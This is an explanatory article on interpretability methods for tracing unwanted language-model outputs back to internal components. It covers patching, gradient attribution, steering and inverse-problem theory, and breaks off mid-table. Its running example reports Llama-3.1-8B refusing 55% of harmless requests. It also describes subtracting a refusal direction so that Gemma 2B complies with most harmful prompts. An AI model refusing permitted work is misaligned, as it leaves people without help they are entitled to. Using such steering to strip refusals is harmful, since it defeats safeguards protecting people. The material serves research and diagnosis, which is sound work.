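# Tracing backward from outputs to locate where unwanted behavior is computed

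## What it means to trace an output back to its source

Backward tracing is a way of explaining one output of a neural network. A researcher works back from the output through the network's internal parts and ranks them by how much each contributed. In AI safety, the network is usually a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, and the output is usually unwanted, such as dangerous instructions, a lie, or a refusal to help with something ordinary. Training formed the network's parts by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs were good enough. Nobody designed the parts for their jobs, so researchers have to infer from measurements which ones produced an output. That makes backward tracing an inverse problem, in which hidden causes are inferred from measured effects. Inverse problems can be ill-posed, which means they may have no solution, several solutions, or one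 that changes greatly with small changes in the data.

A chat model may refuse when a user asks it to label the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" as positive or negative. Tracing that refusal back to its source means finding which internal parts of the model produced it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies cases like this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Before any intervention, the model refused 55% of the harmless requests used to test for this fault. Older models had a cruder form of it. The original Llama 2 refused everyday questions like how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program), an example from *XSTest* (2023), a suite of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

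### The parts of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, the software draws the next token from them, and the process repeats. Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Each candidate token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every candidate, so the difference between two candidates' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

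Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. It starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and copies more from the positions that match better. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately using simple units called neurons.

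Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the stream, so the stream at any depth is a sum. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) writes this sum as Xⱼ = Σₖ cₖⱼ, with one term for each component that has written to position j. Here, a component is any internal unit that an analysis can change, and it can be smaller than a head or block. *Weight Patching* (2026), for example, treats each MLP neuron as a separate writer. The researcher chooses the set of units, or basis, before tracing starts.

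### The common procedure

Most of the work in this field follows the same steps.

1. Choose an output score, a single number that stands for the behavior. For the refusal it could be the log-probability of an answer that opens with "I can't" minus that of an answer that opens with "The sentiment".
2. Choose a contrast, in which the behavior is absent. This can be a similar request that the model answers. It can also be a different completion of the same prompt, as in the work of Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, at OpenAI.
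3. Estimate how much each component contributed to the difference in score.
4. Rank the components by that estimate.
5. Intervene on the top candidates, one at a time, and measure what happens to the score.

The last step checks the results of the earlier ones. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call this verification in *AtP*. They go down the ranked list and test each candidate with a real intervention, which weeds out components that only looked important. This doesn't find important components that the estimate wrongly ranked near the bottom, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

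Steps 1 and 2 define what the researcher is locating. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with the same phrase in Italian shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows which parts handle the landmark. The comparison misses any part that behaves the same way in both runs, no matter how much the answer depends on it.

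The same applies to refusal. Maskey and colleagues averaged a model's activations (its internal numbers on a given run) over harmful requests that it refused, then subtracted the average over harmless requests that it answered. The result is a direction in the space of activations along which refusal seems to vary. They then repeated this using harmless requests that the model refused in place of the harmful ones. Both results could be called "the refusal direction", but at layer 17 their cosine similarity was only 0.41, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap.

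The choice of score matters as much as the choice of contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A yes-or-no score is worse because it misses components that move the model most of the way to a different answer. They prefer the logit difference, which is close to a linear function of the residual stream. But the logit difference also falls when an intervention simply damages the model, because the damage flattens all the model's predictions and the refusal was the favored answer. This looks the same as finding the cause of the refusal, so the two log-probabilities should be checked separately.

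Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion about methods that divide credit for a prediction among the input features rather than the model's internal parts. The results of these methods have meaning only relative to a reference point and other assumptions, which papers often leave unstated. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

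### Estimating contributions

The cheapest estimate requires no intervention. Since the final residual stream is a sum, a logit difference is a sum too, and direct logit attribution reads off the terms. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the exact split for two candidate answers y and y′:

logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·e + Σᵢ w·aᵢ + Σₗ w·mₗ) / ρ

Here e is the embedding, the aᵢ are the outputs of the heads, the mₗ are the outputs of the MLP blocks, w is the direction that favors y over y′, and ρ is the overall size of the stream, which the network divides by at the end. In Qwen, one of the models in that paper, fourteen heads carried half of the direct effect and 46 carried 80% of it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's term by the token position the head read from. The arithmetic is exact, apart from the choice of how to treat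 ρ, but it attributes each contribution to the last component that wrote it. If a head in layer 5 picks up the word "kill" and a head in layer 30 converts that signal into a refusal, the method attributes the whole effect to the head in layer 30.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and measures the change in the score. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods remove everything the component was carrying, so a head that tracks the language of the prompt may look essential to refusal only because the model can't write a coherent refusal without it.

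Activation patching is more selective: it replaces a component's activation with its value from the contrasting run, so it alters only what differs between the runs. It works in two directions. In the restoring direction, a researcher copies an activation from the refused run into the answered run. If a refusal appears, that activation was sufficient to restore the behavior. In the removing direction, the copy goes from the answered run into the refused one, and if the refusal disappears, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. (The literature calls these denoising and noising.)

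A component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Suppose the model refuses only when components A and B are both active. Removing either one stops the refusal, but restoring either one alone does nothing. If instead A or B is enough by itself, which is called overdetermination, restoring either one produces the refusal, but removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who ran only the removal test would then wrongly rule out both. Real transformers can come close to overdetermination. Some contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

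The main problem with activation patching is the amount of computation it takes, since every component needs its own run of the model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching estimates all of those effects at once. It relies on the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly, which a single backward pass through the network supplies for every component. The estimate is

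(activation in the contrasting run − activation in the original run) · gradient of the score

and it takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Both factors do some work. As Dupre la Tour and Mossing put the distinction, the gradient alone picks out what could most strongly cause an answer, whereas multiplying by the difference in activation restricts the list to what was active on this occasion and did cause it, at least by this estimate.

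Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which applies the same formula to connections between components. To score each connection, or edge, it multiplies the difference in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 32,491 such edges. The scores matched circuits that people had found by hand better overall than the slower method of actually patching the edges. But a method that ranks components well can still measure their effects poorly. On a task of completing Python documentation, the estimates tracked the true patching effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice too large on average.

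### Where the gradient misleads

Attribution patching extends a tangent line from one run to the other, which is accurate as long as the score changes at a steady rate in between. When the rate varies, the estimate can be badly wrong, as the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), shows. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and is nearly flat at both ends. A model choosing between two answers uses the sigmoid to convert the logit difference z into the probability of the first.

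Suppose the logit difference in favor of refusal is 6, so the probability of refusal is σ(6) ≈ 0.9975. Replacing the 6 with 0 lowers the probability to 0.5, an actual drop of about 0.50. The gradient of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.00247 at 6. Multiplying the gradient by the difference therefore predicts a drop of 6 × 0.00247 ≈ 0.015, which is too small by a factor of about 34. A component whose removal would lower the probability of refusal from 0.9975 to 0.5 would therefore rank near the bottom. Starting from the other run overestimates the change instead. The gradient at 0 is 0.25, so the predicted change is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

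Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for input features, replaces the gradient at one end with its average along the straight line between the two. Five evenly spaced points are enough here:

| Input z | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.229 | 0.122 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

The average is 0.083, and 6 × 0.083 ≈ 0.50, the true drop. This works because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's gradient along a path gives exactly the change in the function between the ends. The attributions therefore sum to the real difference in output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

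How finely one samples the path affects the result. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied the idea to edge attribution patching by running the network on blends of the two prompts' embeddings at five steps, one at the far end of each fifth of the path. The same placement in the sigmoid example would give 0.35, which is crude but far better than 0.015.

Completeness requires the credit assigned to the inputs to add up to the change in the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that credit. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could have changed, gives each input half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan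 and colleagues concede that preferring one method is "somewhat subjective".

A researcher can avoid the plateau in the example by scoring the logit difference instead of the probability, but that doesn't help with plateaus inside the network. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key varies, the softmax in an attention head becomes a sigmoid. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one word is on the flat part of that curve. They found that attribution patching had ranked many such components far too low, and they fix this by recomputing the attention step exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. They also found that attribution patching can miss a component whose direct effect on the output almost cancels its effect through later layers, because a small error in either one can bring the estimate to zero.

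*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by the estimate. Path averaging with ten points cut the error from 18% to 3% on a GPT-2 task of picking the right name, but only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. The simple sigmoid example does not predict this remaining error. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from curvature in the component itself. They recommend screening every component with the estimate, which takes little compute, and correcting only those with a large second-order term.

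### Circuits, latents and steering

Researchers often take the highest-scoring connections from a ranked list and call the result a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behavior. To test it, they replace everything outside the circuit with values from the contrasting run. If the behavior survives, the circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the original and contrasting prompts. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the model's connections and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. A task can have more than one faithful circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on the same task and found different circuits that performed the same computation.

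Heads and neurons are convenient units, but a single one often takes part in many unrelated behaviors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides alternative units. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation as a sum of a few directions, called SAE latents, chosen from a very large set. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use about 2 million latents, many of which correspond to a recognizable theme. A researcher can ablate or patch a latent, or estimate its contribution with the same gradient formula. Attribution graphs link features like these into a diagram of how the model produced one answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the latents whose activity differs most between a misbehaving model and a normal one do not necessarily cause the misbehavior.

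Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. The stream h at some layer becomes h + αs, where s is the direction and α the strength. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed s as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, answered none of 100 harmless prompts when s was added, and complied with 80 of 100 harmful ones when s was subtracted. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use steering as the final check in their procedure because it tests a candidate with a different method from the one that selected it.

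### Prediction, control and computation

Findings like these can support three different claims about a component. Its activation may predict whether the model will refuse. Altering the component may change the behavior. Or the component may compute the behavior, turning information that does not yet settle whether the model will refuse into information that does. The over-refusal experiments on Llama show why evidence of prediction or control is not enough to establish computation, though people easily make that inference.

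Maskey and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a layer's activations, to predict whether a request had been wrongly or rightly refused. The probe was almost perfectly accurate from layer 1, where the model has done hardly any processing. As they acknowledge, the probe may just have detected differences in wording, because the two groups of requests came from different datasets and used different words.

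Steering at layer 30 alone, late in the network, cut over-refusal from 55% to 17.55%. This is useful for reducing over-refusal, but it doesn't show that the decision to refuse is computed in layer 30, because a strong enough change to the residual stream can override a decision already computed in earlier layers.

The evidence on computation is much weaker. The team ran the removal test on single heads, copying each head's output from an answered request into a refused one. The three strongest heads, all in layers 29 and 30, each reversed only 3 of 49 refusals. Maskey and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many parts of the model contribute to refusal, but they say the experiments do not identify the responsible circuits. The numbers would also be low if refusal were overdetermined, because a second sufficient pathway would still produce it after any one head was removed. The choice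 of score could also explain the low numbers, because counting reversed refusals misses a head that lowers the log-probability of refusing without changing the outcome.

To show that the refusal is computed in a particular place, a researcher would want to run restoring and removing tests, measured with a continuous score, and then a held-out intervention. A held-out intervention is a change to the network that wasn't used to form the explanation, and whose result the researcher correctly predicts from that explanation. The restoring test isn't enough on its own because an activation copied from the refused run already reflects all the upstream computation in that run. A late head that only relays the decision therefore passes as easily as the component that made it.

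## Inverse problems: recovering hidden causes from measurements

The over-refusal experiments on Llama could not determine whether many heads each contribute a little to a refusal or whether any one of a few pathways is enough to produce it. Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty when they infer causes from effects, and mathematicians have worked out when the inference can succeed.

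Suppose a known process A turns unknown causes x into data y, so that y = Ax. Calculating y from x is the forward problem, and calculating x from y is the inverse problem. In a CT scan, for example, the scanner records how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body, and software solves the inverse problem of calculating the densities inside.

### Hadamard's conditions

Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, trace the usual test for such problems to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

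1. A solution exists for any data.
2. The solution is unique.
3. The solution depends continuously on the data, so that shrinking the error in the data shrinks the error in the answer.

A problem that fails any of the three conditions is ill-posed. Hadamard introduced the idea in 1902 and came to believe that physically meaningful problems are well-posed, according to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009). However, Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, describe the vast majority of practical problems in science and engineering as ill-posed.

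Two unknowns are enough to see what goes wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ be the contributions of two components to an output score, and suppose a researcher can only measure them together:

x₁ + x₂ = 10

The pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all fit, though the second component contributes nothing in (10, 0) and everything in (0, 10). Repeating the measurement doesn't narrow the choice, because each repetition gives the same equation. If noise made one repetition come out at 10.2, the existence condition would fail too, since no pair adds up to both 10 and 10.2. That failure is easy to handle with least squares, the standard remedy, which accepts the closest fit, here any pair that adds up to 10.1.

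Now add a measurement that weights the components slightly differently:

x₁ + x₂ = 10
x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 10.05

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01x₂ = 0.05, so the unique solution is (5, 5). If the second reading had been 10.06, the solution would have been (4, 6). A change of 0.1% in one reading would have moved each contribution by 20%. The two measurements are so similar that the answer depends on the small difference between them, which noise easily swamps.

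Strictly speaking, this system does satisfy the third condition. Bednarski and Roith note that when a linear problem has finitely many unknowns and a unique solution, the solution always depends continuously on the measurements, so the correct term is "ill-conditioned". The condition number, the largest factor by which relative errors can grow, is about 400 here. Problems about continuous functions, however, can fail the third condition. If a researcher computes the slope of a measured curve and the noise is a ripple of height δ with k waves per unit length, the error in the slope can reach 2πkδ. If k is large, a ripple too small to see on a plot can still make the computed slope badly wrong.

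### What regularization adds

The usual response to an ill-posed problem is to solve a neighboring problem that is well-posed. Regularization does this by adding a preference. Instead of looking for any x that fits, the researcher minimizes

‖Ax − y‖² + αR(x)

where the first term measures the misfit to the data, R(x) is a penalty on unwanted answers, and α sets how much the penalty counts.

A common penalty is the sum of squares, which favors small values. Given only x₁ + x₂ = 10, the solution with the lowest penalty is (5, 5), whose squares sum to 50, compared with 100 for (10, 0) and (0, 10). Another penalty is the number of nonzero causes, which is two for (5, 5) and one for each of the other pairs, so those pairs tie. Finding the answer with the fewest nonzero causes becomes intractable when there are many possible causes. In practice, researchers instead penalize the sum of absolute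 values, which also tends to produce answers with few nonzero causes, as Schönlieb and Shumaylov explain. In this example, that sum is 10 for all three pairs, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Changing the preference changed the answer, even though the data stayed the same. If the true contributions were (10, 0), the least-size rule would still return (5, 5), which would fit the data just as well.

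The same thing happens when regularization removes instability. With the sum of squares as the penalty and α = 0.01, the two-equation system gives about (4.98, 5.00) whether the second reading is 10.05 or 10.06, so the answer no longer jumps. But if the truth was (4, 6), the regularized method consistently misses it, even with an accurate reading that would have let the unregularized calculation find it.

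Bednarski and Roith derive the penalty from probability theory. If the noise follows a bell curve, then penalizing the sum of squares amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that the causes follow a bell curve centered on zero. This can be a good assumption. A researcher who has reasons to expect few causes, or small ones, should use those reasons, but they must come from outside the measurements that the penalty is helping to interpret.

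### Locating activity in the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) shows what this looks like with a physical system. Electrodes on the scalp record voltages, and neurologists want to know which parts of the brain produced them, for instance before surgery for epilepsy. Grech, Cassar and colleagues (2008), in *Review on solving the inverse problem in EEG source analysis*, write the problem as

M = GD + n

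Here M holds the scalp readings, D the strengths of many small current sources inside the head, and n the noise. G describes how current at each place in the brain affects the reading at each electrode, and researchers calculate it from a physical model of the head. There are usually fewer than 100 electrodes and far more candidate sources, so the solution isn't unique. It is also highly sensitive to noise.

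More electrodes would not fully solve this. *Bioelectromagnetism in Human Brain Research* notes that infinitely many arrangements of sources inside the head produce exactly the same field outside it. Every method therefore has to add a constraint, which affects its results. *Sparse EEG/MEG source estimation via a group lasso* reports that least-size solutions are blurry and contain "ghost sources" that do not exist, even when the data have no noise. Penalizing absolute values gives sparser solutions, but Grech and colleagues cite experiments in which that penalty also produced spurious sources, and they report that it handles noise even worse.

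Some users of the least-size rule justify it biologically. *ASCT*, a software pipeline for this kind of analysis, defends the preference for low-energy solutions by citing the evolutionary pressure on organisms to save energy. Whether or not this argument is correct, it is the right kind because it relies on something other than the scalp readings.

The best check is to apply these methods to a source whose position is known. In *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation*, researchers passed small currents through electrodes implanted in 11 patients and tried to locate the currents from the scalp. Across the 3,619 solutions with a goodness of fit of at least 80%, the average error ranged from 10.3 to 26 mm, depending on the depth of the source and the skull conductivity the researchers assumed. Grech and colleagues cite 5 mm as the accuracy to aim for. An estimated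 source can therefore fit the readings well and still be a centimeter or two from the true position. Part of the error comes from assumptions about G, which the mathematics treats as known.

### What is hidden in a network

Unlike brain-imaging researchers, who measure from outside the skull, a researcher with a language model's weights can read every activation exactly and rerun the model with any of them changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, treats a network and its inputs as a causal model whose structure researchers already know. Any question about what the output would be if one activation had a different value therefore has a definite answer, which researchers can find by running the network with that change.

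Researchers can read every activation in a network, which is a big advantage over neuroscience and weakens the comparison. They still have to work out which parts of the network to consider and how much each part contributes to the behavior, because the activations alone don't show either.

Even with full access to a model, researchers can't measure everything. The effect of changing one component can depend on what else has changed, so a complete account would have to cover combinations of changes. Thirty-two components that can each be normal or altered have more than 4 billion combinations, and a real model has far more components than that. Researchers can only test a sample of the combinations and infer the rest, so they still face an inverse problem.

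Several explanations can fit the same measurements for two reasons, which need different treatment. Sometimes the observations are too few or too weak, and restricting the allowed explanations, as regularization does, can help. The behavior may also be overdetermined, meaning that the network contains more than one pathway sufficient to produce it. A preference for simple explanations would then pick one pathway and hide the others. *Dead Salmons* recommends more targeted interventions for this case.

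### Designing the measurements

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, puts interventions on a network into the same form as the brain problem:

y = Ax + w

Each row of A records which components the researcher pushed in one intervention and how hard. The matching entry of y is the change in the output score divided by ε, the overall size of the push. The unknown x lists the effect of each component, averaged over a set of prompts, and w is the part of y that Ax does not predict.

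If an intervention changes only heads 2 and 5, with strengths a₂ and a₅, the predicted response is a₂x₂ + a₅x₅. One such measurement isn't enough to determine either effect, but with enough independent equations from other combinations, the researcher can solve for each head's effect. Patching one component at a time is the special case in which each row of A has a single nonzero entry. If the researcher always changes two components together by the same amount, their columns in A are identical and no algorithm can separate their effects, as in the x₁ + x₂ = 10 example.

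Erramilli attributes w to three sources. The network's response is nonlinear, the measured responses contain sampling error, and the chosen basis may describe the network badly. For the first two he proves a bound:

|w| ≤ (L/2) · ε · ‖Da‖² + τ/ε + ν

The first term comes from the response's curvature, which L limits. In that term, ‖Da‖² is the squared distance, averaged over prompts, that the intervention a moves the activations when ε is 1. The other two terms split the sampling error. τ is error in the raw change in score, for example from limited numerical precision or randomness in the model's outputs, and dividing by a small ε magnifies it. ν is the sampling error that doesn't grow as ε shrinks. The bound has no separate term for a bad basis.

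The bound shows why very large and very small interventions both fail. Suppose, to pick round numbers, that curvature contributes 0.1ε and the raw error contributes 0.001/ε:

| Size of the intervention, ε | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error from curvature | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Error magnified by division | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Sum | 0.101 | 0.02 | 0.101 |

The best size is in the middle, where the two errors are equal. Erramilli didn't estimate L or τ for a real model, so an experimenter can use the formula to decide what to vary, but not to choose a specific setting.

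Each measurement of a network also changes the network, unlike adding an electrode in EEG, which leaves the brain as it was. An intervention that touches many components can push the activations further from their normal values, where curvature has a larger effect, so the choice of A also affects w.

There is no inverse problem for infinitesimal changes. As ε approaches zero, exact derivatives replace the noisy division, w disappears, and attribution patching computes every entry of x in a single backward pass. But that pass does not measure w for finite changes, and every actual patch, ablation or steering vector is finite.

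### Tests with known answers

Erramilli tested the approach where he could check the answer, as the neurologists did with their implanted electrodes. The first test used a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden Markov models, random processes that emit visible symbols according to a hidden state. He divided the network into 32 coordinates, one for each pairing of a layer with a token position, and patched each one separately to get a reference map. Then he tried to recover the map from interventions that changed several coordinates at once.

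Twelve of these aggregate measurements were enough to recover the map. Twelve equations can't determine 32 unknowns on their own, so the method, orthogonal matching pursuit, also assumes that there are few causes. The recovered map correlated with the reference at 0.989 and explained 93.5% of the variance in responses to interventions not used for fitting. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squares, needed 32 measurements to predict equally well, the same number as patching each coordinate separately. The assumption of few causes worked here because four of the 32 coordinates accounted for 98.4% of the squared size of the map. Twelve measurements would not have been enough for a map with many moderate effects.

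In the same transformer, attribution patching was less accurate for larger interventions. It explained 94.3% of the variance in held-out responses at size 5 but 81.8% at size 8, where the real response had begun to level off while the gradient's prediction kept growing. Multiplying the whole gradient map by one number, fitted on some finite interventions, raised the size 8 figure to 96.0%, or to 94.8% when only eight interventions were used for the fit. This suggests that the gradient map in this case had about the right pattern of effects and was wrong only in scale.

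Rescaling can't repair a map that is missing an effect entirely. In the earlier example, refusal needs components A and B together, so restoring either one alone does nothing. If the response is proportional to the product of the two activations, the gradients for both are also zero in a run where neither is active. Every method that adds up separate effects will show no effect for either component.

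To test this, Erramilli simulated a system with 64 candidate components and planted four effects. Two came from single components, the third appeared only when two particular components changed together, and the fourth came from a pair that imitated redundancy. He gave each method 256 measurements. The additive methods, including attribution patching with and without rescaling, each explained less than half of the variance in held-out responses. More data would not have helped, because the equation they fitted had no terms for effects that depend on pairs of components.

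Adding a column to A for each product aᵢaⱼ solves this. With 64 components, that means 2,016 extra columns and 2,080 unknowns in total. Only four of the unknowns were nonzero, so searching for a small number of causes worked again. The search found the interacting pairs and predicted held-out responses accurately with 64 measurements at size 5 and 72 at size 8, whereas testing each pair separately would take 2,016. Access to gradients reduced the number of measurements further. A Hessian-vector product measures how the gradient changes along a chosen direction, and 12 to 24 of these, combined with an ordinary gradient, were enough.

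Two further results from this system affect how to read a circuit diagram. Erramilli added noise and found that the method could still identify the interacting pairs after its estimates of their strength had become too poor to predict responses. He also gave a component with no effect the same on-off pattern as a real cause throughout the fitting data. Both explained the data equally well, and only interventions that switched one without the other could distinguish them. This problem arises easily with pairs. If two components are always on or off together, then aᵢ, aⱼ and aᵢaⱼ are identical columns, so two separate effects and one joint effect fit the data equally well.

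These conditions were favorable because the planted effects were few, the response was exactly quadratic, and the list of candidates contained the right pairs. In pretrained models, name selection in GPT-2 required an interaction term, but interaction terms had no detectable benefit for one measure of refusal in a Qwen model.

### When the description changes the answer

Erramilli supplied the right components for the simulated system in advance. Nobody can do that for a trained network, so his third test kept the computation fixed and changed the components. He used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers and labels the residual stream directions that hold each program variable. Two of his programs detected the symbol A followed immediately by B.

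The compiled network has a direction that records whether "A then B" has occurred. When the basis included this direction, an additive map predicted the detector perfectly. Erramilli then restricted the basis to the identities of the previous and current symbols, which the network has before it combines them. With this basis, the additive map explained only about half of the variance. Adding pair products restored perfect prediction, and the method selected the correct pair, "previous symbol is A" times "current symbol is B".

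So the same computation is additive in one basis and an interaction in the other. Whether two components interact depends partly on the network and partly on how the researcher divides it into components. This is a more serious problem for the comparison with the brain than the difference in visibility. A current in the brain has a location whichever coordinates the neurologist uses, but a network has no single list of parts to which behavior can be traced.

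Erramilli also checked that the network used the detector. Setting the detector directions to zero, just before the output, destroyed the prediction. Writing back a version rebuilt from pair products restored the output completely, while a version rebuilt from additive terms restored only about 55% of the output's variance. For one of the programs, the additive version had reproduced 93% of the variance in the detector. It had mostly captured the common case, in which the pattern is absent, and missed the rare case that the output depends on. A high score for reconstructing an internal quantity can therefore hide a failure on the event a safety researcher cares about.

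According to Erramilli, three things cannot be determined from responses alone. One is the basis, and another is whether a direction that controls a behavior belongs to the mechanism behind it. In the hidden-Markov transformer, he deliberately steered with a direction that mixed the target state with an unrelated one. The error in the target fell from 25.02 to 4.81, but the unrelated state moved about twice as much as it had without steering. If he had measured only the target, the mixed direction would have seemed correct. Checking whether a direction belongs to the mechanism requires an independent reference, such as the exact probabilities available for this toy process or the compiler's labels in Tracr.

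The third is the set of prompts. The map x is an average over them, so if a model refuses weapons questions by one route and medical questions by another, the map may describe neither route. The researcher can't tell from the responses which prompts belong together and has to decide, and the resulting map is valid only for prompts like the ones chosen.

### An impossibility theorem

Erramilli's tests show that some methods fail on some systems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about methods that score a model's input features. Their theorem covers any method that is linear and has the completeness property of integrated gradients, although the starting point can be an average over many baseline inputs. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets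 the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular form of the order-averaging method in the previous section.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- f(z) = z
- g(z) = 3z up to z = 0.5, and 2 − z after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 in both cases. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g, so the score alone can't be used to predict whether the output will rise or fall.

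The theorem extends this to nearly any pair of behaviors near the input, under two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighborhood of interest, as the 0 does here. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside the neighborhood with simple piecewise-linear behavior outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are. The sensitivity and specificity of any rule that decides between the two behaviors from the score alone then add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which a coin flip also achieves.

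A worst case over all possible models might never arise in trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did noticeably better than chance on images.

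The theorem is about input features, but the same construction should apply to path-averaged scores for internal components, because the layers above any point in a language model form a network whose inputs are the activations at that point. How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. In the example, 1 is exactly how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, which is what a patching experiment measures. But someone planning to steer the model needs to know what happens if the component becomes slightly stronger, which that number does not measure.

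These methods all work if the model is linear. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient perfectly distinguishes sensitive from insensitive features. For larger changes, a researcher can try them and measure the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the question is whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect a sensitive model with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ, with no false alarms. Five trials therefore give at least a 92% chance of detection. However, the number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials.

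Another option is to seek a less detailed answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features one by one fails even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, but that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where individual scores can't. For the two components at the start of this section, that would mean reporting that they contribute 10 together, which the measurement establishes, without dividing the 10 between them.

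## A tiny logic network whose explanations can all be counted

Overdetermination is easiest to see in a network with one input and two internal components. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the input X is either 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. Suppose 1 stands for a harmful answer and a researcher wants to know which component produces it.

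Removing just one component, by fixing it at 0, doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Removing both fixes the output at 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. Three circuits are therefore perfectly faithful: A alone, B alone, and A and B together.

Preferring the smallest circuit, a form of regularization, makes the problem worse because it rejects the only correct description, A and B together, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so any rule that treats components alike must rate them equally and can't break the tie.

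Interventions on single components do settle the question. If a circuit leaves out a component, it implies that changing that component has no effect, and the researcher can check this:

| Input X | Intervention | Actual output | Output if the circuit is A alone | Output if the circuit is B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
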